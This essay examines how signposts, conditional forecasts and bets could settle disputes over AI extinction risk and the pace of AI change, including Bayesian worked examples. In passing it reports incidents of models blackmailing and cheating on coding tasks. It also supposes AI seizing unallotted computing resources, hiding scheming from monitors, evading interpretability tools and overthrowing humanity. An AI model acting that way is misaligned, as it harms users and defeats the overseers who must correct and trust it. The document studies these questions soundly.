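# Signposts and bets for settling disagreements about AI risk

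## What signposts and bets are supposed to settle

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree sharply about where it is heading. Pessimists think advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, while optimists think a catastrophe is unlikely. Much of the argument concerns events that nobody can observe yet, so some participants have tried to tie their views to earlier events. They say in advance what would change their minds, publish dated predictions, and occasionally bet money against each other. A *signpost* is an observation that someone names beforehand as evidence for one view over another.

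### The dispute about extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold one of the bleakest positions in the debate. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about AI for more than twenty years, and Soares is the institute's president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they claim that if any group builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

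Developers train a modern AI by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers little by little until the system's output scores well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls the result "grown, not crafted", a phrase Lawfare highlighted in its review. They infer that developers cannot tell which motives have grown along with the skills. They compare training with natural selection, which favoured creatures that left offspring and unpredictably produced a species that loves ice cream. They argue that an AI with such accidental motives might behave well while it is weak, but once it could win a conflict with humanity, it would pursue its own aims and kill people as a side effect. In their view, engineers can test their safety methods only before that point, but the methods must work after it on the first attempt.

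Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject both the analogy with natural selection and the idea that there will be only a single attempt. They point out that natural selection can act only on genes, which contain nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent acts on the whole network directly. Gradient descent looks to them more like upbringing, in that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too. They also expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances and not in others, much as Microsoft can today. During that period, developers would find and fix faults, as engineers did with cars and aeroplanes.

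That reply depends on the faults being visible in the middle period. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they will be. They argue that an AI that developers have repeatedly trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its motives are.

### The dispute about pace

A different pair of opponents disagrees about how fast AI will change the world. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the years ahead. They predicted that over the following decade superhuman AI would have a larger impact than the Industrial Revolution. AI that changes the economy or society at least as much as that revolution did is called *transformative AI*. They based their prediction on a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research, producing better systems that do the next round faster. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the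 AI Futures Project's reply to critics, they expected this loop to begin within two to ten years.

The critics were Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who published AI as Normal Technology in the same month. They compare AI to electricity. They see a long chain of steps between a new capability and its effect on society. A company has to turn the capability into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Better AI speeds up only some of these steps. They note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

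On this view, a laboratory breakthrough would not be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. They applied the same reasoning when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, telling readers who then came over to their side that those readers had misunderstood the thesis, which is about slow effects and does not depend on slow progress. This makes signposts hard to find, and the two camps have since found, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that their predictions for the next few years largely overlap.

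### Why argument has not been enough

Opponents in both disputes interpret the same facts in opposite ways. Yudkowsky and Soares list incidents of AI misbehaviour: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, an earlier Claude model cheating on coding tasks, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say a theory of alien drives predicts such incidents. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are thoroughly human, so the incidents favour a theory of human drives.

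The two sides of the debate over AI's pace disagree even about how widely doctors use it. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and concludes that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both figures may be correct, since "use" covers everything from transcribing notes to choosing a treatment.

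The two sides also disagree about how much the feedback loop in AI research matters. Alexander considers it decisive. Narayanan and Kapoor barely mention it in their original essay, because they believe the obstacles lie outside the technology and no improvement in its design can remove them. They describe the two positions as worldviews, each with its own vocabulary and way of interpreting evidence, and they think written rebuttals mostly fail to address the views they are meant to rebut.

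*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that ideally rational people must believe the same thing if they start from identical beliefs and it is common knowledge among them what each now believes and that all are rational. People who disagree about AI risk do not start from identical beliefs, so the theorem does not guarantee that they will agree. They also disagree about more than facts. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises in debates about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Observations can bear on the factual and causal premises, but they cannot settle how much risk is acceptable.

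### Cruxes, signposts and the rules for reading them

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view of a larger dispute. The term comes from CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. CFAR gives the example of two people who disagree about whether pupils should wear school uniforms. They discover that the supporter believes uniforms make it harder for rich and poor children to judge each other by their clothes, while the opponent considers this wishful thinking. If each would switch sides on learning that they were wrong about this effect, they have found a "double crux". CFAR counts that as progress even before anyone checks who is right, because the two now agree on which question their dispute depends on.

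To check a disputed claim, the two sides need something to observe. Suppose a local school is about to introduce uniforms, and a supporter and an opponent of the policy agree that a fall in taunts about money would favour the supporter. The number of taunts is then a signpost. The opponent also expects richer pupils to show off with phones instead of clothes, and poorer pupils to start stealing the phones. A rise in thefts would be a *warning sign*, a signpost that counts in favour of danger. In the AI dispute, a corresponding warning sign would be a system taking computing resources that nobody gave it.

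The parents still have to settle which incidents count, who counts them, over what period, and what happens if the school changes how it keeps records. These are the *resolution criteria*, the written rules for deciding whether a prediction came true or who won a bet. Without them, each parent could look at the same school a year later and claim to have been right.

### How far an observation should move someone

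Probability theory has a rule for how much an observation should change a belief, and the rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean that one possibility is a quarter as probable as the other, which comes to a probability of one in five. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence: how many times more probable the observation is if one view is true than if the other is. Then

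posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where "prior" means before the observation and "posterior" means after it.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, works through an example of a medical test. There are four healthy patients for every sick one, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, which raises the probability of sickness from 20% to about 43%. Counting patients gives the same odds, since out of 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick and 24 of the 80 healthy test positive. The positive result is good evidence of sickness, but the patient is still more likely to be healthy.

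The same reasoning applies when a theory about AI replaces the illness and a signpost replaces the test. An optimist might give the pessimistic theory odds of 1 to 99, while a pessimist gives it 4 to 1. They agree that a certain observation is three times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false. If that observation occurs, the optimist should go from 1% to about 3%, and the pessimist from 80% to about 92%. Both would be reasoning correctly, but the gap between them would widen from 79 percentage points to 89. The optimist would need five such observations in total, each independent of the others, before thinking the theory more likely true than false.

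Evidence is less able to settle a disagreement when people also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the blackmail incident as more probable if AI systems have alien drives, and Barnett and colleagues treat it as more probable if the drives are human. By Bayes' rule, the same incident should then make each side more confident in its own view. This is the reason for insisting that signposts be named beforehand, when people must commit to a rough ratio without knowing which side it will favour. If the ratio is 1, the event should not change anyone's view, however dramatic it is.

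### What each instrument asks of a participant

Stating a condition for changing one's mind is the least demanding step. Narayanan and Kapoor did this when they conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself recursively. They did not have to say how probable that was, or by when it might happen. Such a statement does require candour, however. CFAR observes that people in an ordinary argument have a reason to hide what their beliefs rest on, because an opponent who does not know will waste effort attacking the wrong points.

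A recorded prediction adds a claim about what will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections. A forecaster needs resolution criteria and a date, and should give a probability, all of which can be done alone. A forecaster who is wrong loses some reputation if someone checks the prediction.

A bet requires odds, a stake and someone to take the other side. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, has a bet with Yudkowsky on human extinction. The odds matter as much as the outcome, as Michael Savage pointed out to Caplan in a comment on a blog post about betting. Someone who thinks an event is 10% likely is right to accept a bet on it at 20 to 1, because he expects to gain an average of $1.10 for each dollar staked. He will probably lose, but losing would not show that his 10% estimate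 was wrong.

A person can do what any of these methods requires without helping to settle the larger dispute. They may say they would change their mind under a condition they are certain will never arise, or win a bet on a question whose answer would not change anyone's position in that dispute.

### What their advocates claim

Advocates say first that these methods expose vagueness. *AI 2027* gives this as the reason for its concrete scenario, saying that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague". CFAR reports that disagreements often dissolve once people define their terms. In its example, someone says that uniforms would halve bullying, realizes how that sounds, and retreats to a weaker claim about overt bullying.

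The economist Tyler Cowen is less impressed with betting. After losing a bet to Caplan about US unemployment, he complained that it "tends to lock people into positions". Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that this was a virtue because it made people state their positions clearly. Cowen also thought that weak wages showed a labour market still in trouble, whatever the unemployment rate was. His objection illustrates that a clearly worded bet can leave open whether it used the right measure.

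A second claim is that predictions and bets reward accuracy. Tabarrok (2012), in *A bet is a tax on bullshit*, defended the election forecaster Nate Silver, who had offered to bet on his own forecast. In a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*, Tabarrok suggested that the New York Times should bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, on a side chosen at random and kept secret from him until after the election. This would have given Silver a reason to get the probabilities right without giving him a reason to root for either candidate.

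Caplan admits in *What a Bet Shows*, on Bet On It, that a single bet reveals little. He trusts betting records more, and had won all 14 of his bets when he wrote the piece. How much such a record proves depends on the odds. Fourteen straight wins would happen by luck about once in 16,000 tries if every bet were a coin toss, but nearly a quarter of the time if each were on something that everyone thought 90% likely.

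The boldest claim is that a clear result forces people to revise their beliefs. Caplan calls a lost bet an "ironclad reason" to have less confidence in the loser's theory and in his judgment. There is little evidence on whether losers do in fact lose confidence. In the handbook chapter *Double Crux*, Sabien marks the method's status as "Preliminary/tentative". Somewhat better evidence comes from adversarial collaborations, which are joint studies by scholars who disagree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports how such scholars answered when asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change and 24% reported none. The largest group, about 41%, gave answers that the researchers could only class as complicated. One scholar in that group said the work had shown when his collaborator's intuition held and when his own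 did.

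## Asking each side what would change its mind

Ajeya Cotra, who studies where AI is heading, thinks AI could transform the world within a few years and with little warning, while Arvind Narayanan expects the change to take decades. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between them that Asterisk published in April 2025, Cotra described a series of hypothetical results and asked Narayanan whether each would change his view.

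Narayanan argued that the outside world limits how fast AI can advance. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) has to learn a job like booking travel partly by failing at it in real conditions. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. He admitted that this claim is too loose for a forecasting site such as Metaculus, which needs questions with clear answers. He still thought people could test it by gathering many indicators and judging which worldview fits them better.

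### What would move Narayanan

Cotra began with transfer, meaning how well an AI's skills carry over from games, code and simulations to messier tasks. Narayanan said that strong transfer from games to open-ended work would be "very much a point against the speed limit thesis", and so would truly convincing simulations. Later he said he would be most convinced by an experiment that developed, purely or mostly in a laboratory, a real-world skill such as driving a car, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

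However, it is hard to show that a skill has transferred, because, as Cotra pointed out, testers don't know what data the company trained the AI on. Narayanan suggested giving a model a phrasebook for a language that was absent from its training data. Cotra had seen a paper that tried this but stopped well short of fluency, and the two agreed that fluency was the result to look for.

Cotra next asked Narayanan to suppose that a small team built an agent that worked well but slowly. It could shop or plan a wedding reliably, but only by triple-checking everything, at a price no customer would pay. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He thinks it will probably take a long time to close the gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably. Cotra, by contrast, suspects that agents lack only one or two abilities,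 such as noticing and correcting their own errors, and that reliability could follow quickly once they have them. When she asked how the experiment would turn out in 2025, he said he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would be enough.

He has since compared the reliability of models that three leading companies released over about 24 months, and he presented the results in a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He counted an agent as reliable if it gave consistent results, coped with small changes in its surroundings, could tell whether it had succeeded, and failed in ways that people could repair. These results support his view, but they don't answer Cotra's question, which was about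 an agent with as much time and money as it needs.

Cotra also asked Narayanan how he would react if a general-purpose assistant arrived in 2025 or 2026 that could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want to use it. He said this "would significantly change my evaluation". In Seoul, he still thought an agent could have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, running without supervision, and handling high stakes.

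The condition about cyberattacks concerns danger more than speed. Cotra asked whether there is any level of ability at which humanity should stop developing AI, at least until it has prepared. Narayanan said he would believe in such a level if attackers were gaining on defenders as AI improved, and that in that case "maybe we should consider where to apply the brakes". He saw no evidence of this in 2025 but regretted that nobody was properly measuring the balance between attackers and defenders. He wanted to revive the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated systems that the US defence research agency DARPA ran until 2016. Defending systems had to respond within seconds and handle every part of securing a complex system.

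A year later there was much more to measure. In the first weeks of a project called Glasswing, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the bottleneck in defence has moved from finding flaws to patching them fast enough. An optimist can reply that the defenders found these flaws first, while a pessimist can point to the flaws that remain open as attackers acquire similar models. The Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, took this as a sign that defenders may be approaching the limit of their ability to keep up. In *Anthropic Mythos*, Blank (2026) urged governments and security companies to start measuring the gap between attackers and defenders, which is roughly what Narayanan had asked for.

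It is also less clear now how Narayanan would respond if the measurement favoured attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) concedes that attackers need not wait for organisations to adapt, so the argument that AI's economic effects will be slow does not apply to them. But the essay recommends strengthening society's defences, and argues that restrictions on what AI companies may release are burdensome and can be evaded. A shift towards attackers might now lead him to call for better defences rather than restrictions on AI.

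The last main condition came from a dispute over whether AI's dangers will give warning. Narayanan expects them to grow gradually enough for people to notice, and he thinks those who call for intervention should propose a continuous measure that people can observe. Without one, he said, their argument has the same structure as a demand for costly preparations because aliens might land tomorrow. Cotra asked what he would conclude if outsiders could see inside AI companies and found staff rapidly deferring to AI systems, letting them act as team leads, handle procurement and move large sums of money. Narayanan called this "really strong evidence that would substantially change my views". He also supported making companies disclose such things, because that would provide the gradual warning he wanted.

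Narayanan set stricter terms for supporting a pause in AI development. Cotra imagined a randomised trial in which AI successfully talked high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan said he could then see "some version of a pause being warranted", but only if the evidence was compelling and openly available models were not competitive with the best ones. If they were competitive, a pause would not keep the ability away from attackers. He and Kapoor have since written that adversaries can match the leading models within months. If that is right, a pause would meet his conditions only briefly, if at all.

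Narayanan never asked Cotra the reverse question. Cotra named transfer as something that distinguishes their worldviews, so poor transfer presumably counts against hers, but she did not say how much.

### Cotra's later indicators

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, Cotra tried to explain why so much discussion had not brought the two camps closer. She thinks each has a ready-made theory of the other's mistakes. People who expect slow change have seen the radio, the computer and the internet arrive without lifting economic growth above about 2% a year, so they distrust any story in which everything goes fast. People who expect fast change have looked into many proposed bottlenecks and concluded that these might keep growth below 1,000% a year, but are no reason to think it must stay at 2% or even 10%.

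She therefore wants data, above all from AI companies, where she expects any explosion in progress to begin. For example, she would like them to publish the share of code changes that AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed. If people still have to approve every change, that limits how fast progress can go. A rising share would show that AI systems are more capable and that companies trust them more. She would also track how far companies hand over other decisions to AI, including management and approvals. These measures would give people a way to quantify the condition about deference.

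Anthropic has partly answered this by reporting that, by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they go in. But Anthropic says its engineers direct and review Claude's work, so Cotra's indicator could be high or low even with Claude writing that much of the code.

Even the share of code that AI writes can be hard to establish. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged that a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was probably false in the straightforward sense, though Amodei had seemingly called it "absolutely true". Public software offers a rough check on the reviewing half. Amplifying, a site that tracks AI agents' contributions to public projects on GitHub, found that 54.5% of 268 agent-written changes accepted by more established projects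 in the summer of 2026 had no human reviewer. The sample is small, and some of the changes without a human reviewer may have had no reviewer at all.

Cotra would trust observed productivity most. If a company found that it was making discoveries faster than before, she said, that would be a "very late but also very clear signal". Randomised trials could provide an earlier one. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial that randomly assigned, task by task, whether software developers could use AI. It found that AI slowed the work down. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that a later METR trial suggested that AI sped work up, though problems with its method limit confidence in the result.

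Cotra puts less weight on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because models soon reach the top score without being able to do everything the benchmark was meant to represent. She would still like companies to publish their best internal scores every three months, whether or not they have a product to launch. Otherwise, a company that was far enough ahead could keep its strongest model to itself.

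Companies have reasons to refuse much of this. Rivals will try to copy them if their research is going unusually fast, and investors may lose confidence if it is going slowly. Cotra would still rather companies publish the information than report it confidentially to a government agency, because she thinks a public alarm would need outside experts to examine the evidence. It would be "very powerful", she said, if someone as sceptical as Narayanan looked at the data and changed his mind.

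### What pessimists have asked for

In *People with p(doom) > 50%*, AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa asked the other side, people who think an AI catastrophe is more likely than not, whether any concrete experimental achievement on current or near-future models would bring their estimate below 25%. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of such a catastrophe.

Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment, said he would change his mind if researchers reached a particular level on a scale he had drawn up for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Another participant paraphrased that level as a method that always uncovers a model's worst properties and what happened to it in training, even if the model is trying to evade detection.

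Other participants asked how anyone would know such a method worked. Researchers could build deceptive models on purpose and see whether the method exposes them. One reply was that this was feasible, but that existing examples were nowhere near good enough. Another was that having a method that works is different from having good reason to believe it works. If researchers have not thought of some form of deception, they will probably leave it out of their test models and also fail to design their tools to catch it.

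A respondent who had worked at OpenAI wanted proof that a model's written reasoning is faithful, so that a model could not scheme without revealing it in what it writes. Someone else thought this "quite likely to happen even 'by default'". The same respondent expected politics to matter more than any technical result, and thought decent regulation and international coordination could bring the probability of catastrophe below 10%. That condition depends on what governments do, so it could be met without showing that the pessimists were wrong about the technology.

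Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, has described what would persuade him that further safety work was worth less than other things he could do. He would probably not be working on safety if he thought human-level AI had less than a 30% chance of arriving within 50 years. He would also stop if enough people whose judgment he respected thought the problem was solved, and he said Yudkowsky, Soares, Paul Christiano and Amodei together would be enough. He found it harder to imagine technical evidence that would directly convince him it was solved, just as he found it hard to imagine what would convince him that an operating system was secure.

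Experiments on today's systems would do little to change some pessimists' minds. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* summarises the views of an anonymous computer science professor who works on alignment at a major AI laboratory. The professor gives an 85% chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. When the interviewer remarked that details of current AI abilities did not sound important to this worldview, the professor replied, "Exactly." The professor expects competition to make our descendants alien to us even without AI, and AI to speed this up. A disappointing benchmark score next year would hardly affect that argument, but a strong objection might, since the professor's confidence rests partly on how poor the existing objections seem.

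Others want a theory first. One of Kwa's respondents asked for mathematics that could predict how far a learning agent's results will fall short of the best possible, even when the agent is building its own successor. Experiments in simple environments would then check the predictions. Pessimists who ask for theory doubt that an AI's behaviour in a test shows what it would do if it were far more capable. Some add that nobody yet knows what it would mean to align a superintelligence, and that they cannot describe the theory that would reassure them. They may be right about the state of the science, but this leaves their opponents with no specific evidence to look for.

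Yudkowsky and Soares doubt experiments for a similar reason. They think a trained AI will sound friendly whatever its motives. Lawfare identifies three open questions on which their case depends: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. People can watch the run-up to superhuman AI as it happens. A takeover attempt would settle the question of overthrow, but too late to help anyone choose a policy.

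### Four tests for a stated condition

A stated condition is most useful to an opponent if it passes four tests:

- People can observe whether it has come true.
- It has a date.
- The person says how far their belief would move.
- The person also says what follows if the condition fails.

The table applies the first three to the clearest statements above. It leaves out the fourth because none of these statements passes it.

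| Condition | Can outsiders observe it? | Is it dated? | How far would the belief move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan: a lab-trained skill works in the real world | Only if they know the training data | No | "Very much a point against" his thesis |
| Narayanan: a slow but reliable agent | Yes, once they agree on a pass mark | No | "Super convincing" |
| Narayanan: a general assistant he wants to use | Yes, by asking him | 2025 or 2026 | It would "significantly change" his evaluation |
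| Narayanan: attackers gain on defenders | Only with a new measurement | No | He would accept that there is a level at which to stop |
| Narayanan: AI companies defer to AI | Only with company data | No | It would "substantially change" his views |
| Hubinger: a method that exposes deceptive models | Disputed | Loosely: "near-future models" | From above 50% to below 25% |

Hubinger gave the clearest answer about size because Kwa had put the numbers into the question. Cotra asked only whether a result would change Narayanan's thinking, and Narayanan answered with adjectives rather than numbers. An interviewer can therefore make a condition much more precise by including numbers in the question.

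A condition that depends on a popular term can be impossible to observe, because people use the term differently. Cotra sat on a panel whose moderator defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panellists expected AGI by 2030, yet eight of the ten expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed them, some retreated to the claim that AGI more or less exists already. Narayanan agreed in Seoul that in a sense it does, because he thinks today's models could transform the economy once people have spent decades adapting to them. If someone promised to start worrying when AGI arrived, people could therefore disagree about whether it was already here or still years away.

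Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor, has the same problem. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan notes that the phrase could describe a program that tries small adjustments and keeps the ones that work, or a system that replaces the creativity of every AI researcher in the world. He and Kapoor have conceded that recursive self-improvement would count against their thesis, yet O'Reilly quotes him as saying they do not expect it to be an exception to the usual slow pattern. The two statements are consistent if it would change their minds only a little, but readers cannot tell whether that is so without a number for how much it would change them.

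The missing fourth test matters because of Bayes' rule. If seeing a result would lower someone's confidence, then looking for it properly and not finding it must raise their confidence, at least slightly. If no general assistant has appeared by the end of December 2026, when the period for it ends, Narayanan can be somewhat more confident and Cotra should be somewhat less, but neither said how much.

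### One condition rewritten

Narayanan's answer about the slow but reliable agent is a good candidate for repair, since the experiment is feasible and only the terms are missing. Suppose someone is 80% confident in a version of his thesis, namely that AI agents will need years of real-world practice to become reliable at each new kind of work. That person could publish the following commitment, in which all the numbers are illustrative:

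> By 31 December 2028, an independent tester gives the best available general-purpose agent 1,000 shopping requests from volunteers, with real money to spend. Nobody helps the agent, and there is no limit on time or cost. The agent passes if the volunteers accept at least 990 of the purchases. Confidence in the thesis falls from 80% to 40% if the agent passes and rises to 90% if it fails. If nobody runs the trial, confidence stays at 80%.

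These numbers have to fit together. Before the trial, the average of the two possible results, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the present 80%. Otherwise the person already expects to change their mind in a particular direction, and should do so now. If *p* is the probability that the agent passes, then

0.4*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) = 0.8

which gives *p* = 0.2. The commitment therefore contains a forecast that the agent has a one-in-five chance of passing. It also implies that a pass is six times as probable if the thesis is false (60%) as if it is true (10%).

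An opponent can check and dispute those figures before anyone runs the trial. Suppose the opponent accepts them but starts with only 20% confidence in the thesis. The opponent should then expect the agent to pass half the time, and their confidence in the thesis should fall to 4% if it passes and rise to 36% if it fails. A pass would narrow the gap between the two people from 60 percentage points to 36, but a failure would narrow it only to 54.

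## Choosing observations that separate the two views

The commitment about the shopping agent gave numbers for both outcomes, so an opponent could answer with their own. Two people who do this for many candidate signposts can compare the signposts before anyone knows the results, and concentrate on those that would change their views most or bring their views closest together.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. It calls for tournaments to also reward people for finding early-warning signs. The Forecasting Research Institute has since developed two scores for the questions themselves and tested them with pessimists and optimists about AI.

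### The probabilities each side gives

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call the long-run catastrophe U, for "ultimate question", and the candidate sign C, for "crux". Each participant gives three probabilities:

- P(U), the chance of the catastrophe
- P(C), the chance that the sign appears
- P(U|C), the chance of the catastrophe if the sign appears

The chance of the catastrophe if the sign does not appear follows from the other three:

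P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)]

The data files for the study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, include the answers of a sceptic with the alias Eve, who put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. She gave a 15% chance that, before 2030, AI would play a part in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks and a security breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. If both happened, her estimate of catastrophe would still be 3%, so the combination is useless as a signpost for her, however alarming it would be.

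P(U|C) is a *conditional forecast*, a probability given on the assumption that some other event does or does not happen. It reflects what the forecaster would infer from the event as well as what the event would cause. Strict AI laws might make the world safer, but their passage could also be a sign that something had frightened governments. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants answered in this broad sense. A high P(U|C) for a new law therefore doesn't mean the forecaster thinks the law is harmful.

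### Value of information

*Value of information* (VOI) is how much a forecaster expects an answer to move a given belief, averaged over the possible answers. The institute measures each move by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(new, old) = new × log(new / old) + (1 − new) × log[(1 − new) / (1 − old)]

Here "old" and "new" are the probabilities before and after the answer, and the logarithms are to base 10. KL comes from a way of scoring forecasts in which a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. It is the improvement they should expect from switching to the new probability, if the new one is right. The value of information weights the two possible moves by how likely each is:

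VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

A sign that would terrify someone can still score low if they think it almost impossible.

People who are nearly certain have little left to learn, so any question scores low for them. The maximum score, for a question that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen, is about 0.24 for someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%, but only 0.0034 for someone who puts it at 0.1%. The institute therefore also reports each score as a percentage of that person's maximum.

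Expressing KL as a percentage of its maximum matters more than the institute's explanation suggests. The institute chose logarithms because it often considers a move from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But in raw KL, the second move is still about nine times as large as the first. The first move is larger, by a factor of about six, only when both are measured as a share of the maximum.

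### Expected change in disagreement

A sign can move two people a long way without bringing them any closer. The institute's second score, which it calls value of discrimination (VOD), measures the expected change in disagreement. If Alice's probability is *a* and Bob's is *b*, their disagreement is

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

The first term is what Bob would gain by adopting Alice's probability if she is right, and the second is what Alice would gain by adopting his if he is. The score compares their disagreement now with what they should expect once they know the answer:

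VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if the sign appears + P(not C) × D if it does not]

Alice and Bob will usually disagree about P(C) too, so the institute blends their answers by multiplying their odds together and taking the square root. The institute calls the question a convergent crux if VOD is positive, which means they should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a divergent crux if VOD is negative, which means they should expect to disagree more.

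### A worked example

Suppose a pessimist and a sceptic are considering whether, by some agreed date, an AI system will take computing resources that nobody gave it. They give these invented answers:

| | Pessimist | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| Chance that the sign appears | 30% | 10% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if it appears | 30% | 0.3% | 29.7 |
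| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 15.7% | 0.1% | 15.6 |

The pessimist's value of information is 0.3 × 0.01223 + 0.7 × 0.00266, or about 0.0055, which is 2.5% of what the oracle would be worth to them. The sceptic's is about 0.000048, which is more than a hundred times smaller but still 1.2% of the sceptic's maximum.

If the sign appears, both people become more worried, but the gap between them widens by almost ten percentage points. The sceptic treats the sign as stronger evidence, multiplying the odds of catastrophe by 2.5 where the pessimist multiplies them by 1.7, but the sceptic's odds start so low that they remain very small. If the sign does not appear, the gap narrows by about four points, almost entirely because the pessimist becomes less worried.

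Blending the estimates of 30% and 10% gives a 17.9% chance that the sign appears. On the institute's scale, the disagreement is now 0.461. It would rise to 0.640 if the sign appears and fall to 0.354 if it does not, which gives an expected disagreement of 0.405. VOD, the expected reduction in disagreement, is therefore 0.056, or 12% of the current level. Measured in percentage points, the expected gap falls by about 9%, from 19.9 to 18.1.

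The two people would disagree about whether to expect the gap to narrow. Using the pessimist's own 30% probability that the sign will appear, instead of the blend, the expected gap is 19.8 points. That is practically the same as now, because a consistent pessimist expects possible rises and falls in their own estimate to cancel out. Using the sceptic's 10%, the expected gap is 17.0 points. The expected narrowing comes almost entirely from the sceptic's greater confidence that the sign will not appear.

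When the sceptic's own estimate will barely move, a good signpost, as a rule of thumb, is one that would worry the pessimist and that the sceptic thinks much less likely than the pessimist does. A sign that would reassure the pessimist is useful only if the sceptic thinks it more likely than the pessimist does.

### Twenty-two forecasters, eight weeks

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the institute's 2022 tournament hardly moved either side. Some readers suspected that the participants had not engaged with each other's arguments for long enough. The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration.

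The institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The eleven "skeptics" had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and two were experts in the field. For the eleven "concerned" participants, the institute sought people likely to put the risk above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

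The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. The institute paid them for up to ten hours a week. The sceptics read a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group. On each call, the pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes.

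The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Not all of this small convergence came from the discussion. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react to it. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the policy response as their reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another only corrected a typing error.

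Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the two groups stayed so far apart. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the other group's own. A few participants still felt misunderstood, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer than eight weeks.

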